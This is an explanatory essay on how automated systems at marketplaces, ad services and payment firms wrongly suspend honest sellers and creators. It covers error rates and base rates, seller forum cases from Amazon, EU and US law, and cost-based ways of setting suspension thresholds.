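# Wrongful account suspensions: how automated systems should weigh errors that cost small businesses and creators their income

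## How automated suspension works and how it goes wrong

Account suspension is when an online platform or payment firm stops an account from trading or earning, temporarily or permanently. Permanent suspension is called termination. Marketplaces such as Amazon, advertising services, social platforms and payment firms suspend accounts to keep out counterfeiters, fraudsters and sellers who take money and ship nothing. The larger ones have far more accounts than their staff could monitor, so software does most of the monitoring and often makes the first decision about whether to suspend. Sometimes that decision is wrong, and a person who has broken no rule loses an income.

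The losses depend on the kind of account. A marketplace seller loses the listings, the customers, years of reviews, often the stock in the platform's warehouse, and the money from recent sales. Amazon suspended the account of Brian Ott, a toy seller in Pennsylvania, a week before Christmas 2019, leaving him unable to reach more than $175,000 he had earned in the previous two weeks, according to Columbia News Service's *Amazon Sellers Struggle with Suspensions, Call for More Oversight*. An advertiser keeps the shop but loses the supply of new customers. A creator, who earns from videos, posts or streams, loses the audience and any revenue the platform has not yet paid out. A merchant who takes cards through a payment firm may keep the website, the stock and the reviews but be unable to charge anyone, and the firm may also hold back earlier takings.

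### From signal to suspension

When a woman opens a shop selling printed gifts on a marketplace, she submits an identity document, an address, a phone number and bank details, and the platform checks them. A failure at this stage can be mundane. Shops use Google's Merchant Center to get their products into its shopping results. For that service, Google's *Account-level enforcement for policy violations* lists problems that include an unverified phone number, insufficient contact information and a missing refund policy, alongside malicious software. Scam shops often have no refund policy, but a legitimate shop may also lack one because its owner hasn't written it yet.

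The platform also looks at whom she is connected to. Fraud engineers do this with a graph, a network of points joined by lines. *InfDetect* (2020), which describes a system for catching insurance fraud in Chinese e-commerce, builds one from log-in records. Each point is an account or a device, and a line joins each account to the devices it has logged in from. The working assumption is that close neighbours tend to be alike, so an account one step away from a known fraudster deserves more suspicion than one with no such neighbour. Hard links of this kind are sparse, and *Behavioral graph fraud detection in E-commerce* (2022) adds "soft" links based only on similar behaviour.

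Once she is trading, more signals come from customer and brand-owner complaints, changes in her sales, and software that checks her listings for forbidden words. *Connecting The Dots To Combat Collective Fraud* (2021) describes a system for one shopping website that logs every event with its time, type, account, and context such as the IP address and location. The system then updates the risk score of each account involved. Any other part of the business can look up that score and act if it is high.

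The system acts when the score, its estimate of the probability of wrongdoing, exceeds a threshold. *Graph Computing for Financial Crime and Fraud Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, describes systems that compare scores with preset thresholds while a transaction is still going through. Computers, phones and local networks can have scores too, and a high-risk one may go on a blacklist that blocks further dealings or on a list for continued monitoring. A bad score for a shared office network could therefore count against a seller who has never met the person whose activity caused it.

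Some newer research has a language model make the judgement. In one example, *GLIP* (2026) instructs a model to act as a risk-control specialist and decide whether an online shop carries "group risk", meaning that it belongs to a cluster of offending shops. The written reasons for a "yes" are links to penalised shops, a naming pattern shared by the connected shops, and low sales. The first two are plausible evidence of a ring, but almost every honest new shop also has low sales.

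If our seller's score crosses the threshold, the system can demote a listing, remove it or suspend the whole account. The seller then receives a notice. In *Account Suspension*, a post on Amazon's seller forum, Seller_zWxKROzj3lBP6 copied an email in which Amazon said it had deactivated the account (its word for suspending it), removed the listings and held the funds, but asked the seller to ship any open orders. The reason Amazon gave was that the account was related to another account that it did not allow to sell. Posts on this forum are reports from people in the middle of a dispute, and they don't show how common such cases are.

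The last stage is the appeal, in which Amazon generally asks the seller for a "plan of action" explaining what went wrong and how to prevent it. A seller who did nothing wrong has nothing to put in the plan. If the alleged offence is a link to somebody else's account, Amazon asks for a detailed explanation of a relationship that the seller may know nothing about.

### Two errors and one small percentage

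A system like this can make two kinds of error. A wrong suspension, or false positive, is the suspension of an account that had not broken the rule or law the platform applied to it. A missed bad actor, or false negative, is an account that keeps trading while breaking the rules or the law. Lowering the threshold produces more wrong suspensions and fewer missed bad actors, and raising it does the reverse. The platform needs better evidence or a better model to reduce both at once.

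Three further quantities determine how many honest people are harmed. The base rate is the share of all accounts that belong to bad actors. The false positive rate is the share of honest accounts that the system suspends. Precision is the share of suspended accounts that deserved suspension. People easily confuse the last two, but a system with a low false positive rate can still have very low precision.

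Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1% are bad. Its system catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest ones, and it suspends every account it flags. (The figures are invented, but nothing in the argument hangs on the exact values.)

| | Suspended | Left to trade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actors | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest accounts | 4,950 | 985,050 | 990,000 |
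| All accounts | 13,950 | 986,050 | 1,000,000 |

The platform could truthfully report that it leaves 99.5% of honest sellers alone. Yet 4,950 of the 13,950 suspended accounts are honest, which is about 35%. The reason is simply that there are 99 honest accounts for every bad one, so a tiny fraction of the honest group is still a large number of people next to the whole of the bad group. In symbols, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of bad actors caught and *f* the false positive rate, then

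precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

which here comes to 0.009 / 0.01395, or about 65%.

The base rate strongly affects the result of that formula, and the platform does not control it directly. If only 0.1% of accounts are bad, the same system suspends 900 bad accounts and 4,995 honest ones, so 85% of those suspended are honest. If 5% are bad, the honest share drops below 10%. This is one reason to be wary when a platform takes a model that worked well on a category of goods with a lot of fraud and runs it across the whole site.

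Published test results show a similar pattern. In one group of test data, a model in *Behavioral graph fraud detection in E-commerce* gave a randomly chosen fraudulent case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 94.6% of the time, but its average precision (precision averaged over possible thresholds) was only 0.309. In another group, the ranking was correct only 75.0% of the time, but average precision was higher, at 0.567. The most likely explanation is that fraud was more common in the second group.

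The arithmetic above also covers only one round of screening, and platforms screen the same accounts repeatedly. If an honest seller had a 0.5% risk of wrongful suspension each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one wrongful suspension in ten years would be nearly 5%. Real errors are probably not independent, because they tend to fall repeatedly on the same people, whose names, households or products happen to resemble what the system is designed to flag.

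Whether 4,950 wrong suspensions are too many depends on how much harm each one does and on what the 9,000 bad actors would have done if the platform had left them alone. An outsider also can't work out the error rate from appeals, because the reversal rate (the share of decided appeals in which the platform overturns its decision) covers only sellers who appealed and got an answer.

### How a rule misfires

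In the cases sellers describe, wrongful suspensions usually come from an identifiable rule that makes sense for most accounts but fails on a particular kind. The percentages don't show this pattern and make the errors look random.

Software that looks only for trademarked words cannot distinguish a brand name from ordinary use of the same word. In *Account Deactivated*, a UK seller trading as Azeeda (posting as Seller_9EVIA75XXLsLl) reported that Amazon's software had flagged listings for containing words such as "Brother", "Forest" and "Puffin". All of these can be trademarks. Brother, for instance, makes printers. But a trademark protects a word as a way to identify a particular maker's goods, and it does not stop anyone from selling a birthday card for a brother.

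According to the seller, Amazon's staff eventually agreed with them about every one of these flags and restored the listings, but Amazon still deactivated their US account. Amazon allowed 72 hours to deal with a violation and took about three days to answer a message, so a single unhelpful reply used up the whole period. Phone staff suggested deleting the flagged listings to buy time, but Seller Support then declined to review them because they no longer existed, even though the violations still counted against the account. Amazon then issued a "critical" violation for having too many violations and deactivated the account, although the seller wrote that it had no suspected infringements outstanding at the time. Amazon rejected the appeals for insufficient information, while the account-health team kept asking for documents to prove that the seller had permission to use the trademarks, and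 about 60 new flags followed.

If this account is accurate, the rule that counted flags was a bigger fault than the word filter. Counting flags makes sense when each one is a separate piece of evidence, because an honest seller may trip a filter once by bad luck but is unlikely to do so 60 times. When all 60 flags come from the same faulty word list, they repeat a single mistake, and the count provides almost no evidence about the seller. The seller also says that a successful dispute restored the listing but left the flag in the count, which made the fault worse.

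Suspensions can also go wrong when Amazon links one account to another. Amazon has a good reason to look for links, since a fraudster who loses one account can open another in a relative's name, but the evidence it relies on can be thin. In *Account suspended as related accounts*, a thread begun by Seller_5IykndgnVBN2z, an Amazon employee explained that the company had deactivated the seller's account because it had found "shared information" between that account and a deactivated one. The employee added, "This does not mean that you necessarily own the other account". In *My Account is deactivated due to relation with another deactivated account*, AFANAYA had lost an account over a link to her husband's, and Amazon's representative asked whether the two used the same computer. In *Amazon Seller Accout Deactivated Due to Linked Account*, Seller_YVZaI0dAkH5bY reported losing an account because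 of his wife's, which belonged to a separate company and had never been used, and said that Amazon would not tell him what the link was.

Without that information, sellers have to guess. A forum user in *Account has been deactivated because my account related to an account* listed possible links: internet address, postal address, telephone number, company directors, bank details, and perhaps a shared warehouse firm. Most of these would be good evidence of a common owner if they linked two strangers, but they are nearly worthless as evidence between a husband and wife, who would be expected to share them. A rule that acts on the match alone treats both cases the same way.

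Suspending linked accounts also spreads mistakes. If the system was wrong to suspend the first account, it was wrong to suspend the second, even if it correctly detected the link between them.

Sometimes the software works as designed but acts on a false complaint. Ott's suspension followed a series of counterfeit claims by well-known toy brands. US law generally lets people resell genuine goods they have bought, and Ott sent Amazon papers showing that the toys came from an authorised supplier, but it still took weeks to get the account back. He told Columbia News Service that he believes some brands knowingly file false claims to get rid of competitors. That is one seller's suspicion, but a brand that dislikes resellers has a motive to complain, and Amazon has made it easy to do so. Its Project Zero scheme, launched in 2019, lets registered brands flag suspected counterfeits or remove them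 directly. Amazon built such tools after brands had criticised it for years for letting fakes through.

### What the law requires, and four positions

In several of these cases, the seller first struggled to find out what the accusation was. Two European Union laws address this problem. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to give reasons for restrictions, hear complaints and accept outside dispute settlement. Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands point out in their *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus* that the DSA's complaint system covers only illegal content and alleged breaches of the platform's terms. A seller whose problem is a technical fault therefore cannot use it. The platform-to-business (P2B) Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), gives firms that reach consumers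 through marketplaces, app stores and social media the right to notice and reasons. It does not apply to online payment services or to many advertising tools, so it leaves out a good share of the people who can lose income through a suspension.

Article 4 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* requires a platform to state the specific facts behind its decision, and to do so 30 days in advance if it intends to terminate the account. A platform can skip both the 30 days' notice and the reasons if it can demonstrate that the seller "repeatedly infringed" its terms. This exception matters in cases like Azeeda's because a tally of uncorrected false flags would look like repeated infringement, although a platform that had already withdrawn the flags should find it hard to use them as proof.

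These rights may also expire. The European Commission has proposed repealing the Regulation as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) sets out a compromise, proposed by the Council's Presidency in April 2026, that would amend the Regulation instead. Under either version, Article 4 would lapse at the end of 2032. The Council agreed its position on the package in October, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

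The law regulates notices and complaints, but mostly leaves open how sure a platform must be before it acts. There are four competing positions on this. The first is that a platform should suspend on suspicion and correct its mistakes afterwards, because a fraudster left trading for another week can do irreversible harm. The second is that it should suspend only when the harm it expects to prevent is greater than the harm it risks doing to an honest seller. The third is that it should have proof and hold a hearing before any suspension takes effect, because nobody should lose their livelihood to an accusation they have had no chance to answer. The fourth, graduated sanctions, is that it should choose from a range of penalties, from a warning to termination, based on how serious and certain the offence is and how often it has been repeated.

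## The case for suspending on suspicion

In August 2026, two trade groups based in Washington argued against H.R. 9799, a bill in Congress that would stop platforms from suspending a seller on suspicion alone. NetChoice is an association of online businesses whose members include Amazon, eBay, Etsy, Meta and PayPal. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represents communications and technology firms, and published its argument through its Disruptive Competition Project. Both groups represent companies that suspend sellers, so they have an interest in keeping suspension easy, but some of their arguments would also apply to a marketplace run by a charity.

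### Why waiting favours the fraudster

Suppose somebody opens a shop on a marketplace and advertises a games console at a slightly low price, but has none to send. Customers who order on Monday expect delivery the following week, so they have no reason to complain until then. By the time they do, the platform may have paid out the takings and the shop's owner may have disappeared. The platform could have acted earlier only on suspicion, based on a new account, a rush of expensive orders and perhaps a bank account that resembled one it had seen before.

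Counterfeit and unsafe goods raise the same problem of timing. NetChoice's *The Online Sellers' Bill of Rights Has a Counterfeiter Problem* argues that catching fakes at Amazon's scale means "acting on strong suspicion before an investigation wraps up". An investigation can be slow for reasons the platform doesn't control. The Disruptive Competition Project mentions authenticity tests, requests for information from brand owners, safety reviews and police inquiries. A phone charger that overheats can start a fire while a laboratory is still testing the sample.

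For the same reason, NetChoice objects to any rule that would make a platform return a seller's stock after 30 days unless the platform could already prove its case. A counterfeiter could then get the stock back by waiting, if the platform needed more time. The worry is plausible, since even Amazon's fast procedure for patent disputes takes around 30 days, although a patent dispute is probably harder to settle than whether a handbag is fake.

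Amazon gives an example of what early action can achieve. In 2025, it predicted that bad actors would copy a new branded product that was spreading on social media, and it blocked the infringing listings eight days before the brand owner shared its intellectual property with Amazon. A product like that may make a good part of its sales in eight days. But blocking a listing is a much milder step than suspending an account.

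Delay is even more useful to a fraudster with many accounts. Amazon's *Trustworthy Shopping Experience Report* (2026) describes bad actors who pay real people to use their identities, open seller accounts in their names and later sell the accounts. Chinese police working with Amazon detained 151 brokers of fake registrations in 2025. Amazon also counted more than 700,000 attempts by bad actors to open selling accounts in 2023, all of which it stopped before they could list a product.

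Suppose a fraud ring has 50 accounts, each taking $500 a day for goods that never arrive. The ring takes $250,000 if the platform investigates for ten days before suspending the accounts, but only $25,000 if it suspends them after one day.

Suspension is a light punishment for a fraud ring, which can treat a lost account as a business expense. It is much harsher for an honest seller suspended by mistake, who usually has only one account and can't replace it. Suspending a ring's account is useful because it stops the sales quickly.

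### What a notice gives away

Platforms also have reasons to keep quiet about why they suspended someone. A fraud ring can treat each notice as feedback. If the ring learns that three of its accounts were suspended for sharing an internet connection with a banned seller, it will get three new connections. The Disruptive Competition Project warns that bad actors could use such information to evade detection, retaliate against the people who reported them, or compromise an ongoing investigation.

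The risk of helping fraudsters evade detection is a good reason to hide how the platform detected something, but a poor reason to hide the accusation. If Amazon tells a seller that it believes a particular toy is fake and asks for the supplier's invoice, a counterfeiter learns almost nothing about the detection system. Links between accounts are a harder case, because the accusation is nearly the same as the signal that prompted it. The seller who lost his account over his wife's unused one couldn't answer the charge without knowing what the link was, but a fraudster given the same information would remove the link.

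Withholding the reasons for a suspension slows a fraud ring down but doesn't stop it from learning what triggers one. A ring with ten accounts can vary the details and see which accounts survive. An honest seller with one account can't run that test and may never find out what went wrong.

NetChoice also argues that handing over the file would tell bad actors "exactly who turned them in", which it says is usually a brand owner who spotted the fake. A small brand that reports an organised gang could reasonably fear reprisals. But a seller accused of faking a particular brand can usually guess who complained. Secrecy better protects a customer or a former employee, and a platform can often protect them by removing their names from the file while still telling the seller what they alleged.

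Both groups mainly object to giving sellers the supporting documents, especially while the platform is still investigating. The Disruptive Competition Project accepts that legitimate sellers should learn why a platform acted and get "a meaningful opportunity to respond", and NetChoice calls a wrongful suspension "a real problem for a real business".

### What Amazon's figures measure

NetChoice supports its case with Amazon's figures. In 2025, Amazon identified, seized and disposed of more than 15 million counterfeit products. The company set up a Counterfeit Crimes Unit in 2020, which has now sued more than 32,000 bad actors or referred them to law enforcement. The total through 2024 was more than 24,000, so the unit added roughly 8,000 in 2025. Amazon also credits its efforts with prison sentences for more than 290 people, averaging 29 months.

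Counterfeiting is a large and organised business, but the number of goods seized doesn't measure how many honest sellers Amazon suspended. Seizures rose from more than 7 million in 2023 to more than 15 million in 2024, which could reflect more counterfeiting, better detection or more raids. In any of these cases, the rate of wrong suspensions could be very low or high. Some of the seizures may have had nothing to do with suspensions, since Amazon's work with Chinese police and brands led to more than 70 raids on manufacturers, suppliers and distributors in 2025.

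Amazon also reports that its automated controls blocked more than 99.9% of "suspected infringing listings" before a brand owner had to find and report them. Presumably Amazon divides the listings it blocked by all the listings that either it or a brand suspected. The figure would then count every wrong block as a success, so it would not measure accuracy. For example, if Amazon blocked 999,000 listings and brands reported another 1,000, the figure would be 99.9%. If Amazon then blocked a further million legal listings, it would rise to 99.95%.

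The figures for 2024 are better evidence. Amazon reported that valid infringement notices from brands had fallen by about 35% since 2020, even though more products were on sale. Over the same period, the number of listing attempts it blocked automatically had risen by more than 250%. Brands have no reason to go easy on Amazon, so a fall in their valid complaints suggests that aggressive blocking does keep fakes out. But nobody outside Amazon can tell how many of the additional blocks hit legal goods.

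Amazon acknowledges that policies meant to protect customers can "create friction for sellers", but its report does not give the number of wrong suspensions or successful appeals. Amazon almost certainly knows how many appeals succeed, and publishing the number would strengthen its case if the number is low. The report also does not separate suspensions on suspicion from suspensions after a full investigation, so readers cannot compare the two to test the argument from speed.

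### The INFORM Consumers Act

Platforms can also get into legal trouble for suspending too few sellers. In the United States, Congress passed the INFORM Consumers Act to deter the online sale of stolen, counterfeit and unsafe goods. It applies to "high-volume" sellers, those with at least 200 sales of new goods and $5,000 in revenue on a marketplace within 12 months. That is about four sales and $100 a week, so the law covers a lot of very small businesses. The marketplace must collect these sellers' bank details, tax number and contact information, and verify them within ten days. At least once a year, it must also have sellers certify that the information is still correct.

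Under the text in the U.S. Code, the Act's main duty to suspend applies to sellers who do not provide the information or certification, not to everyone who fails verification. The marketplace must first send a notice and allow up to ten days for a response. The suspension applies to "future sales activity" and ends when the seller complies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, says in its summary that marketplaces must also suspend sellers who provide false information, but the text requires suspension for a false statement only when the seller made it to keep some contact details from customers.

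A seller may also send a document on time that the marketplace can't verify. The Act does not name this as a ground for suspension, but the marketplace risks failing in its own duty to verify. The FTC puts the civil penalty at $50,120 per violation. The Act has no penalty for suspending an honest seller by mistake, so a cautious compliance department will suspend when in doubt. Marketplaces are free to do so, because the FTC describes the Act's requirements as "a floor, not a ceiling".

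Enforcement hasn't yet focused on slow suspensions. The shopping platform Temu agreed to pay a $2 million penalty under the Act, but the Justice Department's complaint was about missing seller information and inadequate ways for customers to report suspicious activity. Marketplaces also face political pressure. In 2025, the Act's co-sponsors, Senators Dick Durbin and Bill Cassidy, wrote to 46 of them asking how they were complying, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

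In one respect, the Act weakens the trade groups' case. Congress wanted to stop counterfeiters and thieves, but it still chose notice, time to respond and an easily reversible suspension for missing paperwork. It also did not tell marketplaces to freeze money a seller had already earned. eComEngine (2023), a firm that serves Amazon sellers, warns that Amazon may also hold payouts when the information is late, but Amazon would do so under its own contract.

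### Complaints as a weapon

The INFORM Consumers Act also requires marketplaces to provide a way to report suspicious activity on the listings of high-volume sellers. The FTC advises sellers to use it if they spot a competitor breaking the law. Competitors are well placed to notice cheating, but a dishonest seller can also file false complaints to get rid of a rival, and needs less evidence to succeed if the platform readily suspends accounts on suspicion.

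An anonymous seller on Amazon's UK marketplace alleged in the summer of 2026 that a competitor had used buyer accounts against him. PPC Land, a news site that covers online advertising, reported the case from his post on Amazon's seller forum. He wrote that a handful of accounts placed orders, asked for refunds and left one-star feedback, then claimed that his goods were counterfeit. Amazon took down the product, then restored it a few days later after he sent invoices. The same accounts then placed more orders and cancelled them within hours, but could still leave one-star ratings, some of which called him a scammer.

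Three days after restoring the product, Amazon suspended his whole account, again citing counterfeiting. He sent the invoices a second time and got an email confirming that he could sell the product, but the account stayed suspended. He said he went from trading normally to not trading at all in under three weeks.

An Amazon representative replied that the concerns were serious, but reported having "almost zero ability to assist with buyer related situations due to limited visibility". The representative also offered a more ordinary explanation, that some brands require resellers to have written permission even if invoices prove the goods are genuine. In such cases, Amazon can restore the product while it continues to review the account. If that was the problem, the seller might have faced it no matter who had complained. The thread does not show which explanation was right or whether he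 got the account back.

Sabotage of this kind would be cheap. The seller believed his competitor was sending the goods on to its own customers, which would have recovered much of the cost. Small shops are also easy targets for bad ratings. According to PPC Land, sellers risk losing their selling rights if more than 1% of their orders lead to negative feedback, a guarantee claim or a card chargeback. A shop with 200 orders exceeds that limit with its third bad order. Sebastian Joseph, who runs a firm that manages Amazon accounts, claimed in August 2026 that people can get a listing suppressed by putting certain phrases in a review. He inferred this from what happens to sellers, and Amazon has not confirmed it.

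Keeping complaints secret protects brand owners from counterfeiters, but it also shields saboteurs and makes false complaints harder for sellers to answer. A platform that won't show a complaint to the seller therefore has to check the complainant itself. In the UK case, that would have meant looking for a few accounts that repeatedly ordered from the same shop, cancelled and complained. Amazon has the data to do this, but the representative dealing with the seller could see almost none of it.

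### Where speed matters

The argument for acting quickly depends on what would happen while the platform investigates. If a shop is taking orders for goods it doesn't have, it defrauds more customers every day. Removing one listing won't help much because the fraudster can put up another. The platform therefore has a strong case for suspending the account at once.

Recalls are just as urgent, and the Disruptive Competition Project is right that a platform must be able to act immediately when it identifies one. But the platform only needs to remove the recalled product. Dozens of shops may have bought the same faulty charger in good faith, and a recall alone is no reason to stop them from selling anything else.

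Paperwork problems can usually wait. A customer is unlikely to suffer if the platform takes ten days to ask about a slight difference between the names on a tax document and a bank account. A mismatch is more urgent when it comes with other signs of trouble. New bank details, a new location and a sudden change in what the shop sells could mean that somebody has bought the account from one of the brokers Amazon describes.

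Old listings rarely need urgent action, unless someone has just discovered that the product is dangerous. If a listing has been up for three years, ten more days add less than 1% to the time it has been on sale.

Some of Amazon's grounds for suspension develop slowly. Amazon says its account-health score can lead to suspension through either a single critical violation, such as a confirmed counterfeit, or an accumulation of lesser ones. An accumulation can take months, and the flag that triggers the suspension may be no more serious than the ones before it. The flags that Azeeda reported, for words such as "Brother", are of this kind, and it is hard to see how taking another week to check them would have harmed customers.

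## The case for setting the threshold by the cost of both errors

A shop taking orders for consoles it doesn't have could get the same risk score as a shop selling birthday cards with the word "Brother" on them, although a week's delay in suspending the console shop would cost buyers far more. The second of the four positions sets the threshold to reflect this difference. The platform works out what each kind of error costs, and suspends an account only when leaving it alone has a higher expected cost than suspending it.

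### Deriving the threshold

The expected cost of an error is its cost multiplied by its probability. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Charles Elkan (2001) gave the general rule that software that sorts things into classes should choose the option with the lowest expected cost.

Let *p* be the probability that an account belongs to a bad actor, C_FP the cost of a wrong suspension and C_FN the cost of a missed bad actor. If the platform suspends the account, it makes an error only if the account is honest, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it leaves the account alone, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Suspending is therefore cheaper when

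(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 0.5 if the two errors cost the same, 0.9 if a wrong suspension costs nine times as much as a missed bad actor, and 0.1 if a missed bad actor costs nine times as much as a wrong suspension.

The rule can justify acting against somebody who is probably innocent. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. The trade groups' argument for suspending on suspicion fits the same formula, with a very large C_FN.

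This version of the formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. In Elkan's fuller version, the cost of each error is how much more it costs than the correct decision on the same account. He also warns against measuring costs from different starting points, a mistake he found in a widely used set of German loan data. Its cost table counted the profit a bank lost by refusing a good customer as a cost, but didn't count the profit from accepting one as a benefit. A platform can make the opposite mistake by counting the same $500 in fees twice, once as a cost of suspending an honest shop and again as a benefit of leaving it open.

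### Whose costs count

Suppose, again with invented figures, a marketplace loses $500 in fees when it wrongly suspends a shop and $4,500 in refunds and bank charges when it misses a fraudster. The threshold is 500 / (500 + 4,500), or 0.10. The marketplace saves money by suspending every account with more than a one in ten chance of being fraudulent.

Both costs rise when losses to other people are included. The honest seller loses $40,000 in sales, stock and reviews, which brings the cost of a false positive (C_FP) to $40,500. Buyers lose $5,500 that nobody refunds, which brings the cost of a false negative (C_FN) to $10,000. The threshold becomes 40,500 / 50,500, or about 0.80.

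Most of the disagreement is about accounts that score between those two numbers. Take 100 accounts with a score of 0.40, of which 60 are honest and 40 are bad:

| | Suspend all 100 | Leave all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the platform | $30,000 | $180,000 |
| Cost to everyone, including the platform | $2,430,000 | $400,000 |

The platform saves $150,000 by suspending all of them, but everyone together loses about $2 million. This can happen without carelessness or malice at the platform, because the seller bears nearly 99% of the cost of a wrong suspension, while the platform bears 45% of the cost of a missed bad actor. A manager who looks only at the company's accounts will see the fraud losses but little of what the suspended sellers lose.

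The same formula gives a very low threshold when the danger to buyers is great. If an account's goods could do $1 million of damage and a wrongful suspension would cost the seller $40,000, the threshold is about 0.04. But C_FN should include only the harm that suspension would prevent. If a fraud ring can open another account the next morning, suspending the old one may prevent only a day's losses.

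Private costs can also push a threshold too high. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces articles from late 2025 about internal documents at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain that the advertiser was committing fraud, and charged suspected advertisers more for ads when it was less certain. By the formula, 95% is the right threshold if a wrong ban costs 19 times as much as a missed scammer.

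Meta may have worried about honest advertisers, but it also had money at stake. According to the documents, Meta earned about $7 billion a year from the most clearly fraudulent ads. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions costing more than 0.15% of Meta's revenue, or about $135 million. That limit included revenue lost from blocking both scam ads and, by mistake, "benign" ones. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents gave a selective picture and that the 0.15% figure was not a hard limit.

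If a platform earns more from a scammer than the scammer costs it, its private cost of failing to suspend that scammer (C_FN) is negative. Elkan's formula then doesn't apply, because it requires an error to cost more than the correct decision. If the platform ignores everyone else's costs, its cheapest policy is never to suspend that kind of account. Counting everyone's costs would raise the threshold for the marketplace in the example and might well lower Meta's.

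### Blackstone's ratio

Lawyers were comparing the two errors long before automated systems existed. In the 1760s, the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, the threshold for conviction is a 10/11 probability of guilt, or about 0.91.

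In *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, Pi, Parisi and Luppi propose that American courts do this calculation. They treat the ratios that judges quote as estimates of how much worse one error is than the other, and want judges to give jurors the resulting percentage. They point out that courts readily quote these ratios but avoid defining "reasonable doubt".

Matthew Hale, a 17th-century English judge, thought it better for five guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to be punished, which implies a threshold of 0.83. Benjamin Franklin put the number at a hundred, which implies 0.99. Neither they nor Blackstone based their ratios on measurement. Meta's 95% threshold is higher than the 0.91 implied by Blackstone's ratio, so on this reading Meta wanted more certainty before banning an advertiser than Blackstone wanted before convicting a felon.

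Platforms have good reasons not to copy a criminal ratio. Blackstone was discussing felonies when many of them carried the death penalty. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) trace the law's bias against wrongful convictions to the cost of punishment, since a prison term is expensive and a court imposes it only if it convicts. The damage from a suspension ranges from a lost weekend to a lost business. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) defends an approach in which the threshold can vary with the severity of the punishment. Under that approach, a platform would require more evidence to terminate an account than to suspend it for two days.

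A criminal court also deals mainly with something that has already happened. If it acquits a guilty burglar, he may or may not burgle again. A fraudster whom a marketplace misses is usually still taking orders, so the cost of missing him (C_FN) is likely to be larger, relative to the punishment, than the cost of a mistaken acquittal in court.

The ratio in the formula compares the harm done by one error of each kind. Blackstone's ratio is also easy to misread as a target for the number of people in each group. In the example in the first section, the platform suspended nearly five honest sellers for every bad actor it missed. With a base rate of 0.1%, it would suspend about 50 for every one it missed, although neither error would have become more or less harmful. A platform therefore can't determine the ratio by counting the people affected.

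### What the platform has to know

The formula needs a real probability, and a risk score often isn't one. Scores are calibrated if they match how often accounts are actually bad. For example, about 80% of the accounts scored at 0.80 should be bad. Elkan says naive Bayesian classifiers, a common kind of model, tend to rank cases correctly but give scores too close to 0 or 1. An account that such a model scores at 0.99 may have only a 70% chance of being bad. Elkan recommends using past cases to find the score that matches the probability the platform wants, and setting the threshold at that score.

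Setting the threshold by the cost of both errors is harder for a platform than for a lender, because a lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, while a platform that suspends a shop never sees how the shop would have behaved. Appeals reveal only some of the wrongful suspensions, so the platform would also need to investigate a random sample of its suspensions, including ones nobody contested.

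Calibration also fails when a model moves to a part of the site with less fraud. Elkan proved a formula for correcting the score. If *p* is correct where the base rate is *b*, then where the base rate is *b′* the correct probability is

*p′* = *b′*(*p* − *pb*) / (*b* − *pb* + *b′p* − *bb′*)

Suppose a platform trains its model on handbag sellers, 5% of whom are bad actors, and then uses it on greeting card sellers, of whom only 0.5% are. Warning signs that give a handbag seller a score of 0.90 should give a card seller a corrected score of about 0.46. With a threshold of 0.80, the platform should suspend the handbag seller but not the card seller. The formula assumes that bad actors look alike in both categories, and that honest sellers do too, so that only their proportions differ. This won't be exactly true, but using the uncorrected score would be a much bigger mistake.

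The costs also vary from case to case. In another of Elkan's examples, a bank loses the whole amount of a fraudulent card payment it approves and earns 2% of a legitimate one. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because the refusal annoys the customer. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 0.40, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 0.04.

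Accounts vary even more than card payments. A sole trader whose only shop supports a family might lose the $40,000 in the example, which gives the threshold of 0.80. A company with five accounts might lose only $1,500 if the platform suspended a spare one, making C_FP $2,000 and the threshold about 0.17. A platform that uses one threshold for both will suspend accounts like the sole trader's too readily or spare accounts too rarely.

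Fraudsters would have a reason to imitate whichever accounts got the higher threshold. Claiming to be a sole trader is easy, so the claim alone shouldn't raise an account's threshold much. Years of delivered orders are harder to fake, though a fraudster could buy an account that has them.

### Making platforms pay for their errors

If a platform ignores costs that fall on other people, one remedy is to make it pay those costs. Steven Shavell's *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability Given the Limited Ability of Corporations* states the standard economic principle that a firm's liability should generally equal the harm it does. The firm then has a reason to take proper care, and its prices include the cost of the harm that remains.

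Shavell states the principle for harm to strangers, not to a firm's own customers. Sellers are customers of a marketplace, and in theory they could avoid one that suspended people carelessly, but they often can't find out its error rate and may have nowhere else to reach the same buyers. The case for liability is much weaker where sellers can easily move to another marketplace.

In the marketplace example, the effect depends on which errors the platform has to pay for:

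| Errors the platform pays for in full | C_FP | C_FN | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $500 | $4,500 | 0.10 |
| Missed bad actors only | $500 | $10,000 | 0.05 |
| Wrong suspensions only | $40,500 | $4,500 | 0.90 |
| Both | $40,500 | $10,000 | 0.80 |

Making the platform pay only for fraud moves its threshold further from the right one, because it has even more reason to suspend anyone slightly suspicious. If it pays only for wrong suspensions, it becomes too reluctant to suspend accounts, though only slightly in this example.

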